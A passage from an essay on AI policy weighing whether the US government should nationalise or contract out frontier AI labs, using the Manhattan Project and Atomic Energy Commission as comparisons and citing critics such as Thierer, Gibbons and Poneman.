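Fortune reports that OpenAI projected in internal documents that it would lose $14 billion in 2026, and that xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Those losses already account for revenue from customers, so if the government took over a firm and shut down its consumer business, it would have to replace that revenue as well as cover the losses. If it kept the consumer business, federal officials would be responsible for a chatbot that competes with Google's.

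Reimbursing the company's costs, as the Commission did for its contractors, would suit this work better than paying a fixed price, because nobody can reliably predict what a frontier training run will cost or achieve. But a company whose costs are reimbursed has only a weak incentive to economize, which would matter more when a single project costs billions of dollars.

### Whether the expertise would survive

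The most detailed argument against a takeover is a thought experiment in which the government forces Anthropic to cede control in stages. First, the government obtains an existing model on its own terms, but better models soon appear. It then obtains the latest model, which still refuses some military requests because of its training. Finally, the government compels the company to retrain the model to remove those refusals.

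The company obeys, but its people stop working late and start producing paperwork to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers resign within about a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Investors worry that the government might take the firm's technology, so the firm struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already promised to buy. The government rescues it with loan guarantees and demands board seats in return. Customers leave as the product falls behind, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

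Each step is plausible, but jhallard invented the sequence to show how coercion could defeat itself, so it isn't evidence of how likely that outcome is. The claim about researchers is the strongest part. Many are rich enough to quit, California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, and much of what they know about training models is not written down. An AI researcher in San Francisco can also join a competitor without moving, whereas workers who knew Hanford's reactors had good reason to stay when DuPont left, because no other town had any.

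The first part of the scenario has been partly tested, and Anthropic did better than the scenario suggests. The government publicly punished the company in early 2026, but about a month later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that several agencies wanted. Nobody forced the company to retrain a model, so the later steps remain untested.

The scenario also assumes that no laboratory is both highly capable and willing to do what the government asks. OpenAI and Google had accepted the Pentagon's terms by May 2026, so the government might find a willing operator without coercing anyone. Still, agreeing to sell access to a model is much easier than giving up ownership of it, and employees who accepted selling access might resign if their company gave up ownership.

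Aschenbrenner's forecast suggests another reply, which is that AI systems may do most of the work of an AI laboratory's employees by the time superintelligence arrives. The employees' knowledge would then matter less, and a government that owned the weights and computers could continue the work after the researchers left. But such a government might not need a company to operate the facility either.

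### A civilian product and a powerful owner

The Commission took over a technology that had no consumer market. AI firms already sell their models to the public, and Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government ownership would damage that market. He says officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, whereas competition lets many people try different ideas. Thierer opposes shared ownership as well as full nationalization, and prefers taxes and regulations that apply broadly.

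This objection is strongest against taking over whole companies. It is weaker against a single government-owned facility for military models, because the firms could still compete for other customers. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point with the example of Boeing, which developed bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. The Commission also gave up its monopoly over civilian reactors after eight years. But a temporary monopoly could do lasting harm in a field that changes as quickly as AI, and the government might not give it up on time.

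Thierer also fears for free speech. A government that owned a widely used chatbot could influence what people read and learn. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has worried about nationalization under leaders such as Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, according to *To whom does the world belong*.

Aschenbrenner replies that private control is more dangerous, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The government at least has courts, elections and soldiers who can refuse illegal orders, and these checks have survived for hundreds of years. AI firms' governance has a much worse record. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

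The courts can check the government only if someone knows what it is doing and can object. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it owned Claude. As the operator of a government-owned model, it could advise against that use or resign, but the government would keep the model. The operating contract would free the Pentagon from suppliers' restrictions, which are one of the few outside checks on how officials use AI. People who think elected leaders should make these decisions will see that as an improvement.

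### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Much of the appeal of an operating contract comes from the success of the bomb program. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

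Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, because both technologies put enormous decisions in one person's hands. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually help others harm millions. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A nuclear weapon does its damage when the president uses it, whereas a model may do its damage later, after strangers have found harmful uses for it, such as designing biological weapons or attacking power grids.

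This difference weakens the case for copying Hanford, because a closed site would not restrict access to a model already on sale. The government could withhold dangerous models from the public if it owned them, but a law restricting releases could do the same while leaving the companies privately owned.

Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, agrees that the analogy "breaks down rather quickly". But in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), he still sees value in the institutions the Manhattan Project left behind and thinks some of their structures could help with AI. For example, Oak Ridge's scientists could test AI models without a secret crash program.

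An article in Lawfare goes further and recommends the Apollo program as a better model. It argues that knowledge of the methods behind modern AI has spread around the world since 2017, so trying to lock it up would probably fail and would slow American research. It recommends that the country instead invent openly and put AI to use throughout society. Following the Apollo model would mean giving up the secrecy that made the Commission's closed plants necessary. The government could still use private companies, since NASA also relied heavily on contractors for Apollo.
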